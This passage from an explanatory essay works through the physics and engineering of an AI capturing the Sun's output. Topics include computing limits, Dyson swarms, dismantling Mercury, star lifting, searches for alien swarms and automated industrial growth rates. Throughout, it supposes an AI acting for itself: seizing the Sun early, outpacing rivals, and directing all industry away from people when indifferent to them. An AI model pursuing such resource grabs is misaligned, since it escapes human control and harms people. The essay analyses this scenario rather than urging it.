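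His estimate for ordinary atoms is 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. If each operation erased a bit, 13,000 tonnes of these computers would use all the Sun's power, and they would have no way to get rid of the heat. An AI with fast, wasteful computers would run out of power long before matter, while one with slow, reversible computers might have plenty of power but too little matter.

### Where to put the collectors

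Wright calculates how much computing a Dyson sphere could do by comparing the entropy of the starlight that arrives with that of the heat that leaves. In an ideal sphere, all the extra entropy comes from computers erasing bits, so the difference gives the number of bits erased. To keep the calculation simple, he assumes that the collectors use optical circulators, devices that let light in without letting it back out the same way. He uses this design to find the limit on computing and doesn't claim that anyone would build it.

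In terms of the star's own temperature, the earlier formula for a sphere's temperature at distance *d* becomes

*T* = *T*⁎ √(*R*⁎ / *d*),

where *T*⁎ and *R*⁎ are the temperature and radius of the star. Four times the distance means half the temperature. The number of erasures per second is then

*r* = (4/3) × (*L* / *kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T* / *T*⁎),

where *L* is the star's output. The factor of 4/3 appears because heat leaving as radiation carries a third more entropy than the same heat flowing into an object at the same temperature. The last bracket allows for the entropy that the starlight already had. At 300 kelvin the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, slightly more than the simple division did.

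Applied to the Sun, it gives the following figures for complete spheres, with Earth's distance as the unit.

| Distance | Temperature (kelvin) | Erasures per second | Area of sphere | Erasures per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,240 | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.01 | 27 |
| 1 | 393 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 124 | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 100 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 39 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 10,000 | 0.0011 |

Bigger, colder spheres do more computing in total, but they use material very inefficiently. If a sphere's mass grows with its area, doubling the mass adds only about 19% to the computing. Wright concludes that the best use of limited material is a small, hot sphere. A single satellite would do best at about 1.6 times the Sun's radius, but it would be nearly as hot there as the Sun's surface, so the melting point of its parts would limit how close it could go. Ordinary silicon chips fail far below 1,240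 kelvin, so computing near the Sun would require more heat-resistant hardware.

Another advantage of small spheres is faster communication. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as Earth's orbit, and less than two minutes to cross one a tenth as wide.

Collectors in a real swarm would also shade each other. If they follow random orbits and their total area equals that of a sphere at their distance, they catch about 63% of the light. With three times the area they catch 95%. The last few percent take the most material per watt, and Wright finds that each extra gram adds very little once the swarm uses about a tenth of the starlight. An AI that was short of material might therefore stop well before its swarm was complete. Yudkowsky's AI, which takes all the sunlight, would need material to be plentiful enough that such small gains were still worthwhile.

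### Why nested shells don't help, with one exception

Wright shows that nesting shells of ideal computers around a star, as Bradbury proposed, yields no more computation than the outer shell alone. Each shell would run on the heat of the one inside it. For a star at temperature *T*⁎, an inner shell at *T*₁ and an outer shell at *T*₂, the inner shell can do 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*⁎ erasures and the outer shell 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁, leaving out the factors they share. The sum is 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*⁎, which is what the outer shell could do alone. If the machinery that extracts energy is less than ideal, adding an inner shell slightly reduces the total.

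The exception is a computer that uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, as every present chip does. How many operations it can do depends on its electricity supply and hardly at all on its temperature. Two shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin could together extract work equal to 1.53 times the star's output, compared with 0.95 times for the outer shell alone. The total can exceed the star's output without creating energy because the outer shell reuses the inner shell's waste heat.

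The inner shell in this example would add less than 1% to the total area, so it would be well worth building if its machinery could withstand the heat. Bradbury's design therefore makes some sense for an AI with chips like today's, but none once the AI has perfected its chips.

### Removing matter from the Sun

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07% of its mass as energy over its whole life. Some people therefore argue that an AI would want the Sun's matter more than its light, either as fuel or as material for computers. Elements heavier than hydrogen and helium make up about 1.5% of the Sun's mass, which is roughly 5,000 times the mass of the Earth.

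The Sun's gravity makes it hard to remove gas from the Sun. Lifting a kilogram from its surface takes *GM*/*R*, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, about 3,000 times as much energy as lifting a kilogram off Earth. If an AI spent the Sun's whole output on this without waste, it could remove an Earth's mass of gas about every 95 years. At that rate, removing the whole Sun would take roughly 30 million years.

Fusion could speed this up, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 other kilograms. But to finish in 10,000 years, an AI would need about 3,000 times the Sun's present output. If its machines wasted a tenth of that, they would have to shed as much heat as 300 Suns. Known physics doesn't rule this out, but nobody has a design for it, and any claim about how fast a superintelligence could do it is a guess.

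A gentler version removes just enough gas to make the Sun burn more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, studied this as a way to keep a planet habitable as its star brightens with age. They used computer models of stars with different masses to work out what mass the Sun should have at each age to keep Earth's sunlight constant. The Sun would need to lose about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Removing this much would use between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's output, depending on the method, and would extend the time the Sun spends burning hydrogen in its core by 6 to 10 billion years.

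A newer simulation found a much smaller gain. In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) followed a single model of the Sun while removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, and the core ran out of hydrogen after 5.1 billion years instead of 4.7 billion. Harry's result is more convincing on this point. The Sun runs out of fuel in its core, and removing gas from the outside doesn't change the core's supply. Scoggins and Kipping acknowledge that their method ignores how a core that formed in a heavier star differs from one that didn't.

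To use the rest of the hydrogen, an AI would have to burn it somewhere else. The giant planets have the same kind of fuel and much weaker gravity. Harry estimates that one type of fusion reaction, using their helium and some of their hydrogen, could yield 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, enough to replace the sunlight that reaches Earth for 9 million billion years. The same fuel would match the Sun's whole output for only about four million years, which is far less than the Sun's remaining life but would be plenty for an AI that wanted to use its energy quickly.

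An AI that wanted the Sun's matter would probably still start by collecting its light. The method Harry describes for lifting gas off the Sun begins with a swarm of mirrors or collectors, which focuses sunlight on a small patch of the surface until the gas there escapes.

### Computing around black holes

Black holes offer far more power than any star. Gas that spirals into one heats up and can radiate around a tenth of its mass as energy, while fusion releases less than 1%. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting at MIT where about 25 researchers asked what a huge artificial mind might look like if it ran on the supermassive black hole at the centre of a galaxy. When such black holes are pulling in gas quickly, they give off 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ watts, which is tens of billions to tens of trillions of times the Sun's output.

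Computers would be hard to run in these places. Around a black hole of a million solar masses feeding at full rate, a computer would have to be about three light years away to stay at 300 kelvin. Ultraviolet light, X-rays and fast-moving gas could destroy panels in less than a million years unless something kept repairing them. Messages between parts of the mind could take days or years. Curtis and colleagues suggest that this delay may matter more than the power supply to whether the result is one mind or a loose federation of many.

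An AI that starts on Earth has no good black hole nearby to draw power from. The one at the centre of our galaxy is about 26,000 light years away, and hardly any matter is falling into it now, so it gives off only a few hundred times as much power as the Sun. The workshop discussed pushing stars into such a black hole to make it brighter, which would take even longer. Even the nearest known black hole of any kind is more than 1,000 light years away. An AI might eventually want to use black holes, but it would need a great deal of energy to reach one, and the Sun is the obvious source.

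### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

The Landauer limit falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will level off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, because the universe's expansion is speeding up. A joule used then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy then would allow more erasures than converting the mass of the whole observable universe today.

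The aestivation hypothesis (to aestivate is to sleep through the summer) is that nobody has seen any aliens because they might be asleep until the universe is colder and each joule powers more computing. Waiting until space is as cold as it will ever get would multiply the computing per joule by about 10³⁰. That full gain is probably out of reach, since at that temperature a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. A more realistic machine would run at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which space will reach in some 270 billion years, and would still get a few hundred million times more computing from each joule than it would today.

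Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must eventually put its entropy into the background radiation, but Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply that any two objects at different temperatures will do as well. For example, a computer could run on the flow of heat between two blocks of rock, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, each needing 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. It could put the entropy from its erasures into the blocks until both reached 250 kelvin. By then their total entropy would have risen by 1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)), or about 446 joules per kelvin, which is enough for 4.7 × 10²⁵ erasures. This result doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so the computer gains nothing by waiting.

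On this view, waiting becomes useful only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to the same temperature. Even then, it could wall off some of the background radiation, let the rest cool, and draw energy from the temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe is an extra reason to take control of as much of it as possible. They admit that their model leaves out much of real cosmology and that a better one might give different results for the very distant future. But their main objection is ordinary thermodynamics, and it seems to refute the original argument.

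Despite the rebuttal, a Dyson swarm would still be wasteful. By radiating its heat into space, it pushes entropy into surroundings it doesn't control while they are still warm, which is exactly what Bennett and colleagues warn against. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible over all time might prefer to stop the Sun from shining and save the fuel. Sandberg and colleagues think stars could be left burning because they lose so little mass, but this works only if the AI can later turn the remaining matter into energy. If it could only use fusion, the hydrogen the Sun burns in the meantime would be a real loss.

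Either way, an AI that planned to wait would still have reason to take control of the Sun early. In Sandberg's scenario, civilisations expand first and then go dormant. Until an AI can stop the Sun from shining, it saves nothing by leaving the light uncollected, because light that escapes can't be recovered. A swarm can't store the energy for later either, because there is so much that it would soon tear the swarm apart.

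Wasted sunlight alone would give an AI little reason to hurry. The Sun has nearly five billion years of steady burning left, so an AI that let a year's light escape would lose about one part in five billion of what remained. It would have stronger reasons to hurry if it cared much more about the near future than the distant one, if a rival might take the Sun first, or if it wanted to reach distant galaxies, which the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying out of reach.

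## Could collectors be built around the whole Sun, and how long would it take?

Known physics allows a swarm of collectors around the whole Sun. In the best-known construction plan, machines would take the planet Mercury apart for material in 31 years. That calculation appears in the preprint of *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) but not in the published version. The paper is about aliens rather than AI. Its swarm would power the launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, which would use six hours of the Sun's output.

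Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task people can perform. A superintelligence would probably gain both abilities sooner than people would. But Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing a machine is compatible with physics is much easier than saying when anyone could build it.

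### The plan for Mercury

Mercury is close to the Sun and has weak gravity and almost no air. The collectors would orbit at about the same distance as the planet, where a complete sphere has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Mercury's mass is 3.30 × 10²³ kilograms. If half of it becomes mirrors and the rest goes into engines or is thrown away, each square metre of mirror can weigh

0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ / 4.21 × 10²² = 3.92 kilograms,

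as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg picture mirrors made of much thinner film, stretched over struts, that focus sunlight onto heat engines. That suits the location, because a complete sphere there would be at about 630 kelvin, too hot for ordinary solar cells.

The schedule depends on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as usable energy.
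2. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the energy lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in the right orbits.
5. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

New collectors supply energy to lift material for more collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, of which 3,000 reach Mercury and 300 go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so one square metre of collector lifts about 1,050 kilograms a year. Each new square metre uses 7.84 kilograms of Mercury, since only half the material becomes mirrors. One square metre provides the material for about 135 more each year, or 670 over the five years it takes to process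 a load.

Six rounds of multiplying by 670 would turn one square kilometre into 9 × 10¹⁶, more than the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ needed for the complete sphere. Six rounds take 30 years, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's result of 31 years and 85 days. Because the growth is exponential, Mercury loses most of its mass in the last four years. Under the fourth assumption, the final load would then take another five years to become working collectors.

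Counting in whole rounds slightly underestimates the time, because material that leaves Mercury late in one round also arrives late in the next. If each kilogram has its own five-year processing time, the same assumptions give about 35 years. The total depends heavily on that processing time.

| Time to process material | Time for collectors to double | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 35 years |
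| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months |

The other assumptions matter less. With a tenth as much energy for lifting, the work would take 59 years instead of 35. Starting with a thousandth of the area would add only seven years. These results support Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop works.

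A lot would have to happen in those five years. The first square kilometre of collectors would produce 3 gigawatts and lift 33 kilograms every second, about a million tonnes a year. Mines, launchers and factories that could handle this much would already have to exist, and they would have to grow along with the collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's model tracks energy and collectors but not machinery. By its figures, a collector takes under three days to generate the energy that went into it, so the growth rate depends mostly on how long the factories take. The 31-year figure is therefore a guess about how fast automated factories can work and multiply, and the best evidence on that comes from industry on Earth.

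The first collectors might also need to be made from different materials. About 70% of Mercury is metal, mainly iron, but nearly all the iron is in the core. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021), which compares possible building sites, lists the crust as 29% silicon, 10% magnesium, 7% aluminium and only 1% iron by weight. The crust is about 35 kilometres thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect more waste at the start because the crust's composition is different.

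### Would the launch site melt?

Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in 79 minutes, so the difficulty is getting rid of the heat rather than finding enough energy.

Suppose the launchers release one joule of heat for every joule that goes into lifting, and the work takes four years. Mercury must then radiate 1.43 × 10²² watts from a surface of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres. The law for heat radiation from a black surface gives a temperature of

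*T* = [1.43 × 10²² / (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 7.5 × 10¹³)]^¼ ≈ 7,600 kelvin.

That is hotter than the surface of the Sun, so there would be no solid ground for a launcher to stand on.

Assuming only one joule of heat per joule of lifting also favors the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg allocate nine-tenths of the energy to things other than lifting, and if all of that became heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 13,000 kelvin. They mention worries about cooling the planet's core and suggest that the core's heat might help power the work, but they don't calculate the surface temperature.

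A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, raises this objection in detail. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would be at 97,000 kelvin. Mirrors alone couldn't heat it that much, because focused sunlight can't make anything hotter than the Sun's surface, but beams powered by electricity could. The post then works backwards from the temperatures that materials can survive. The table does the same, first assuming that the heat equals the energy used for lifting, then that it is nine times as much.

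| Surface temperature (kelvin) | What happens at about this temperature | Years needed, equal heat | Years needed, nine times the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rock and iron are still solid | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 | Rock and iron melt | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 | Rock and iron boil | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | Tantalum hafnium carbide, among the most heat-resistant solids known, melts | 53 | 470 |

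These times assume that Mercury keeps its present surface area. It would shrink as the work went on, leaving less surface to radiate heat from, so each time would be about two-thirds longer. The objection is therefore correct that 31 years is far too short with collectors this heavy and launchers of ordinary efficiency on the ground.

### Ways around the heat

Storing the heat inside Mercury wouldn't help. Heat equal to the lifting energy would warm the planet's rock and metal by about 11,000 kelvin even if it spread evenly, which it wouldn't, because heat travels only about 25 metres through rock in a decade.

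Better launchers could help a great deal. Finishing in four years at 2,000 kelvin would require launchers that release no more than 0.5% of the lifting energy as heat. Armstrong and Sandberg say that superconducting coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, could in theory approach perfect efficiency. But known superconductors work only when very cold, and these would sit on nearly molten rock.

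Much of the other heat could be produced away from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a factory in orbit that processes the material, which would move most of the nine-tenths off the planet. The blog post suggests moving some of the launch heat as well. Machines on the ground would throw rock a few hundred metres up, and a heavy metal scoop passing in orbit would catch it. The collision would heat the scoop, which could then cool in space. Nobody has worked out whether a scoop could survive this or how soon it could make another pass.

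An AI could also build more slowly. At 2,000 kelvin and with equal heat, it could add about 0.07% of the sphere each year. After ten years the collectors would cover 0.7% of the sphere and catch about 16 million times as much sunlight as Earth receives. The heat limit would delay the complete swarm by centuries, but it would not leave the AI short of power in the meantime.

The most promising answer is to use less material. Armstrong and Sandberg got 3.92 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury's mass over the collectors' total area, and did not work out how light a collector could be. Their film alone, a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would weigh about 8 grams per square metre. If a complete collector with its struts and engines weighed 39 grams per square metre, a hundredth of the original figure, an AI would have to lift only 1% of Mercury. With equal heat at 2,000 kelvin,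 this would take 14 years.

If the collectors were that light, the AI might not need Mercury. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. If half of this were usable, it would make about 70% of a sphere of the light collectors at Mercury's distance, but less than 1% of a sphere of the heavy ones. Asteroids have very weak gravity, so lifting material off them takes little energy, and they are spread out, so each could radiate its own heat. They get only about a fiftieth of the sunlight that Mercury does, which would slow the early stages unless collectors nearer the Sun sent them power.

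The length of the whole project therefore depends mainly on how much a working collector weighs and how fast the factories are, and nobody knows either. With light collectors and fast factories, a swarm is physically possible within a few decades. With heavy collectors, it would take many centuries, and nobody alive today would see it finished.

### Two designs closer to present technology

Smith's own proposal is much smaller. Within fifty years of the start of construction, 5.5 billion satellites orbiting Mars would supply 18.35 terawatts, as much power as humanity used in 2019. Factories on Mars would build the satellites from local material, and electromagnetic launchers would send them into orbit. Smith thinks work could begin by 2040.

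Smith prefers Mars to Mercury because Mars is easier to reach and cool enough for people and ordinary electronics. A spacecraft needs to change its speed by 2.83 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mars, compared with 12.58 for Mercury. The BepiColombo probe was due to take seven years to get to Mercury, while an earlier probe reached Mars in seven months. An AI that works through machines wouldn't have to meet the needs of human workers, so Mercury's much stronger sunlight would matter more.

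Two of Smith's numbers need correcting. The study puts Mars at 1.88 times Earth's distance from the Sun, but the correct figure is 1.52, and 1.88 is the length of Mars's year in Earth years. Mars therefore gets about 1.5 times as much sunlight as Smith assumes. The abstract also gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74% to 2.77% of the Sun's output. Even 0.74% of that output would be about 150 billion times the power the swarm is supposed to supply, so the percentages probably refer to the light that hits the satellites.

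Smith's swarm would take longer to build than Armstrong and Sandberg's and would supply less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. Both plans use some of the energy they capture for further construction. The gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan lets this feedback run without limit through fully automated industry.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considered a swarm of silicon solar cells. The cells have to stay cool to work well, so Peters placed them at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, also taking Earth's temperature into account. A partial sphere there would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and deliver 4% of the Sun's power as electricity, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ watts.

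Peters's partial sphere needs 8 grams of silicon for every watt. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan weigh 1.3 grams per watt, and the engines could add at most another 1.3 grams. Mercury couldn't supply enough silicon for Peters's design. About 30% of the planet is rock, and if this rock contains as much silicon as the crust does, Mercury has about 3 × 10²² kilograms, less than a quarter of what the partial sphere needs. An AI would have to break up larger planets to build it with silicon cells, so it would have a good reason to look for a collector that uses less material or a more common one.

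### Traffic around the Sun

A finished swarm would need constant attention. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what would happen if the collectors stopped steering. If they cover a fraction *F* of the sky as seen from the star and follow random orbits, each one can expect a collision after about

*t* = *P* / 2π*F*,

where *P* is the time a collector takes to go round the star. For a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months. At Mercury's distance it would be two weeks. A swarm that covered only 1% would last a hundred times longer, which at Mercury's distance is still less than four years.

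The destruction then speeds up, because collectors on crossing orbits hit each other at many kilometres a second and each collision produces fragments that can destroy more collectors. Lacki estimates that such a cascade could grind down a full swarm at Earth's distance in a little over two days. The swarm's own gravity would also pull collectors out of place, but this takes about a thousand orbits, so collisions are a much more urgent danger.

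Careful design would help only up to a point. Lacki suggests circular belts at slightly different distances from the star, each tilted a little more than the last, so that neighbouring collectors move in nearly the same direction. But two circular orbits of the same size always cross if they are tilted differently, so each belt needs its own thin, mostly empty shell of space. A swarm dense enough to catch most of the light would probably need more belts than would fit this way. Every collector would then need engines and navigation to pass through gaps between the others. Even in a well-spaced swarm, the planets' gravity could make orbits cross within millions of years.

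For an AI that stayed in control, preventing collisions between collectors would be routine maintenance. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the collectors would need careful coordination, but think the collectors would have more than enough energy for small course corrections. The danger would be greater if several AIs were fighting over the Sun, because any of them could start a cascade of collisions by steering a few collectors into the others.

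Some structures, such as a "Dyson bubble", might avoid crossing orbits. A Dyson bubble is a cloud of sheets so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity, so they don't need to orbit. A perfectly reflecting sheet would have to weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre, a fifth as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's film. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that such a cloud can keep its shape without steering, with its own gravity helping to hold it together. Light scattered among the sheets could make it unstable under some conditions, mainly at the edge. A complete bubble at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need less than a tenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, but nobody has built power equipment anywhere near as light as these sheets.

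McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found that when two bodies orbit each other, a rigid ring or shell around the smaller one can hold its position under certain conditions. A rigid shell around the Sun would still drift, because the Sun is far heavier than anything that orbits it.

### Looking for swarms around other stars

Astronomers have kept looking for swarms since the searches with the IRAS satellite. In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 300 parsecs for excess infrared light. They compared visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with infrared surveys, and rejected stars that seemed young because dust around young stars had confused the IRAS search. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs (small, dim red stars) that appeared to give off between 7% and 17% of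 their light as infrared. A partial swarm at 100 to 300 kelvin could produce this pattern. Later work added three more candidates.

At the wavelengths that mattered, images from the WISE telescope's infrared survey were too blurry to separate objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). So a distant galaxy full of hot dust, almost directly behind a star, would look like extra heat from the star itself.

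Wherever astronomers have looked closely enough at a candidate Dyson swarm, the excess infrared light has come from a galaxy that appears near the star in the sky. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, used sharp radio images to trace one candidate's infrared excess to a galaxy with an active black hole, about five arcseconds from the star. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at candidates D and E and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm as warm as these seemed to be would lie so close to its star that the telescope would see a single point. At a wavelength of 15 microns, the star supplied only about 2% of the light from candidate D and 10% from candidate E.

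For the other seven, the best evidence is *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), in which Ren, Garrett and colleagues used existing images to measure how far the centre of the infrared light was from each star. They compared these distances with those for 155 ordinary M dwarfs and found strong signs of a background galaxy for candidates B and C, and suggestive signs for A. The evidence was ambiguous for F, H and J, and they found no clear sign of a background galaxy for candidate I.

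But they had found no clear sign for candidate D either, and the Webb telescope showed a galaxy there. Candidate I therefore remains unexplained, but that doesn't make it likely to be a swarm.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to explain only a few of their candidates. They estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any one star and applied it to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 galaxies close enough to cause confusion. They don't consider 60 a good estimate either, because other checks would have caught many of these cases, but it shows that coincidences could easily explain seven candidates.

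If every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the search will have found no swarms among five million stars. If it could have recognised every swarm, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one star in 1.7 million has one. The real limit is much weaker, because Gaia would record no visible light from a completely enclosed star, and dust can hide or imitate a thin swarm. Zackrisson and colleagues describe the project's earlier limits as relatively weak except for swarms that cover nearly all of a star.

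A swarm may not last long after its builders are gone, according to Lacki. Even 340 planet-sized screens orbiting a star at Earth's distance would last only about a million years before colliding, and a Dyson swarm would have far more objects. Lacki estimates that if every Sun-like star had once had such a set of screens, and nobody maintained them, about one in 20,000 of those stars would still have its set.

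As with the IRAS results, finding nothing is only weak evidence about whether an AI could build a swarm. It does make it less likely that technological civilisations are common and that they find this kind of expansion both easy and attractive. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, but nobody has seen any sign of them. Civilisations may be very rare, they may seldom want to expand, or the engineering may be harder than calculations suggest. The searches can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

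## How fast could automated industry grow on Earth before it moves into space?

The plan for taking Mercury apart depends on how fast automated factories can build more factories. Nobody has built a set of factories that copies itself without human labour, but researchers have used governments' detailed records of what industry uses and produces to estimate how fast one could grow.

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Today, a company that doubles its machinery also has to find people to run it. With capable enough robots, factories could build both the machinery and the robots to run it, so growth would compound. The speed of this growth is measured by the doubling time, which is how long industrial capacity takes to become twice as large.

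### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. (Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

In the first stage, AI does the planning while people still do the physical work. A worker might carry a phone whose camera lets an AI watch the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this advice would roughly double output, that better-run firms would triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a combined gain of about tenfold. This gain can happen only once, because there are limits to how efficiently people can work.

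In the second stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as a network of factories could together produce every machine in the network.

The third stage uses very small machines that build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect these to multiply faster because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. Fruit flies and rats show that fairly complex things can copy themselves this quickly, but neither can make steel or computer chips.

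Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year at the start of the second stage. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital. This ignores the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for that. They add that better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

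The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its construction cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and got twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot made in an existing factory. Building new factories, and building them quickly, would raise the doubling time to one or two years. Replacing paid designers and managers with AI could lower it to about one year.

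Forethought puts less weight on the robot estimate, which is slightly inconsistent. The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Both are much faster than the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years.

### What industry's own records imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*).

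The latest detailed American tables are for 2017. Binder took 398 industries from them and added records of the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. He then replaced human workers with robots and computers but left production methods as they were. If households consume nothing and industry reinvests everything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. *A* gives the materials and services that industries use up per unit of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the stock of equipment and buildings needed per unit of yearly output. The growth rate is *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it.

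Suppose, for example, that an economy has only one industry, and that out of every dollar of output, 50 cents goes on materials and 5 cents on replacing worn-out machines. The other 45 cents can buy new machines. If a dollar of yearly output requires 75 cents' worth of machines, then the growth rate *g* is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or about 14 months.

The real tables give similar results. In the table below, each row adds a complication to the row above it. Under the wartime schedule, factories run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and in the last column they run every hour of the week.

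| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, wartime schedule | Doubling time, no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels twice as costly | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in installing equipment and buildings | 14 months | 9 months |
| Part of output goes to people | 26 months | 15 months |

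Including robots changes the doubling time little because they would be cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 for a robot that works nearly all the time and replaces about four people. Even if robots were ten times as expensive and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the second row's doubling time on the wartime schedule would rise only to about 18 months. He also checked 18 countries with less detailed tables. With free labour, the doubling times ranged from 1 to 1.8 years, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, which he left out because of problems with their data.

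The first four rows assume full reinvestment. An AI that controlled all industry and was indifferent to people would have no reason to make anything for them, so the last row wouldn't apply.

Today's economy couldn't grow this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift toward machinery while keeping living standards at or above today's level. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double for the first time, but only 2.3 more years to double again.

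Better methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Factories without people wouldn't need offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some of the best methods are old. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if labour cost almost nothing.

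Methods that factories on Earth have already used could therefore achieve the Mercury plan's eight-month doubling time, though nobody has tried any of them on Mercury.

### Why energy comes first

Energy payback time is how long an energy source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on these panels and used all its energy to make more of them could grow at a rate of at most 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, so it would take at least *T* ln 2, or about a week, to double.

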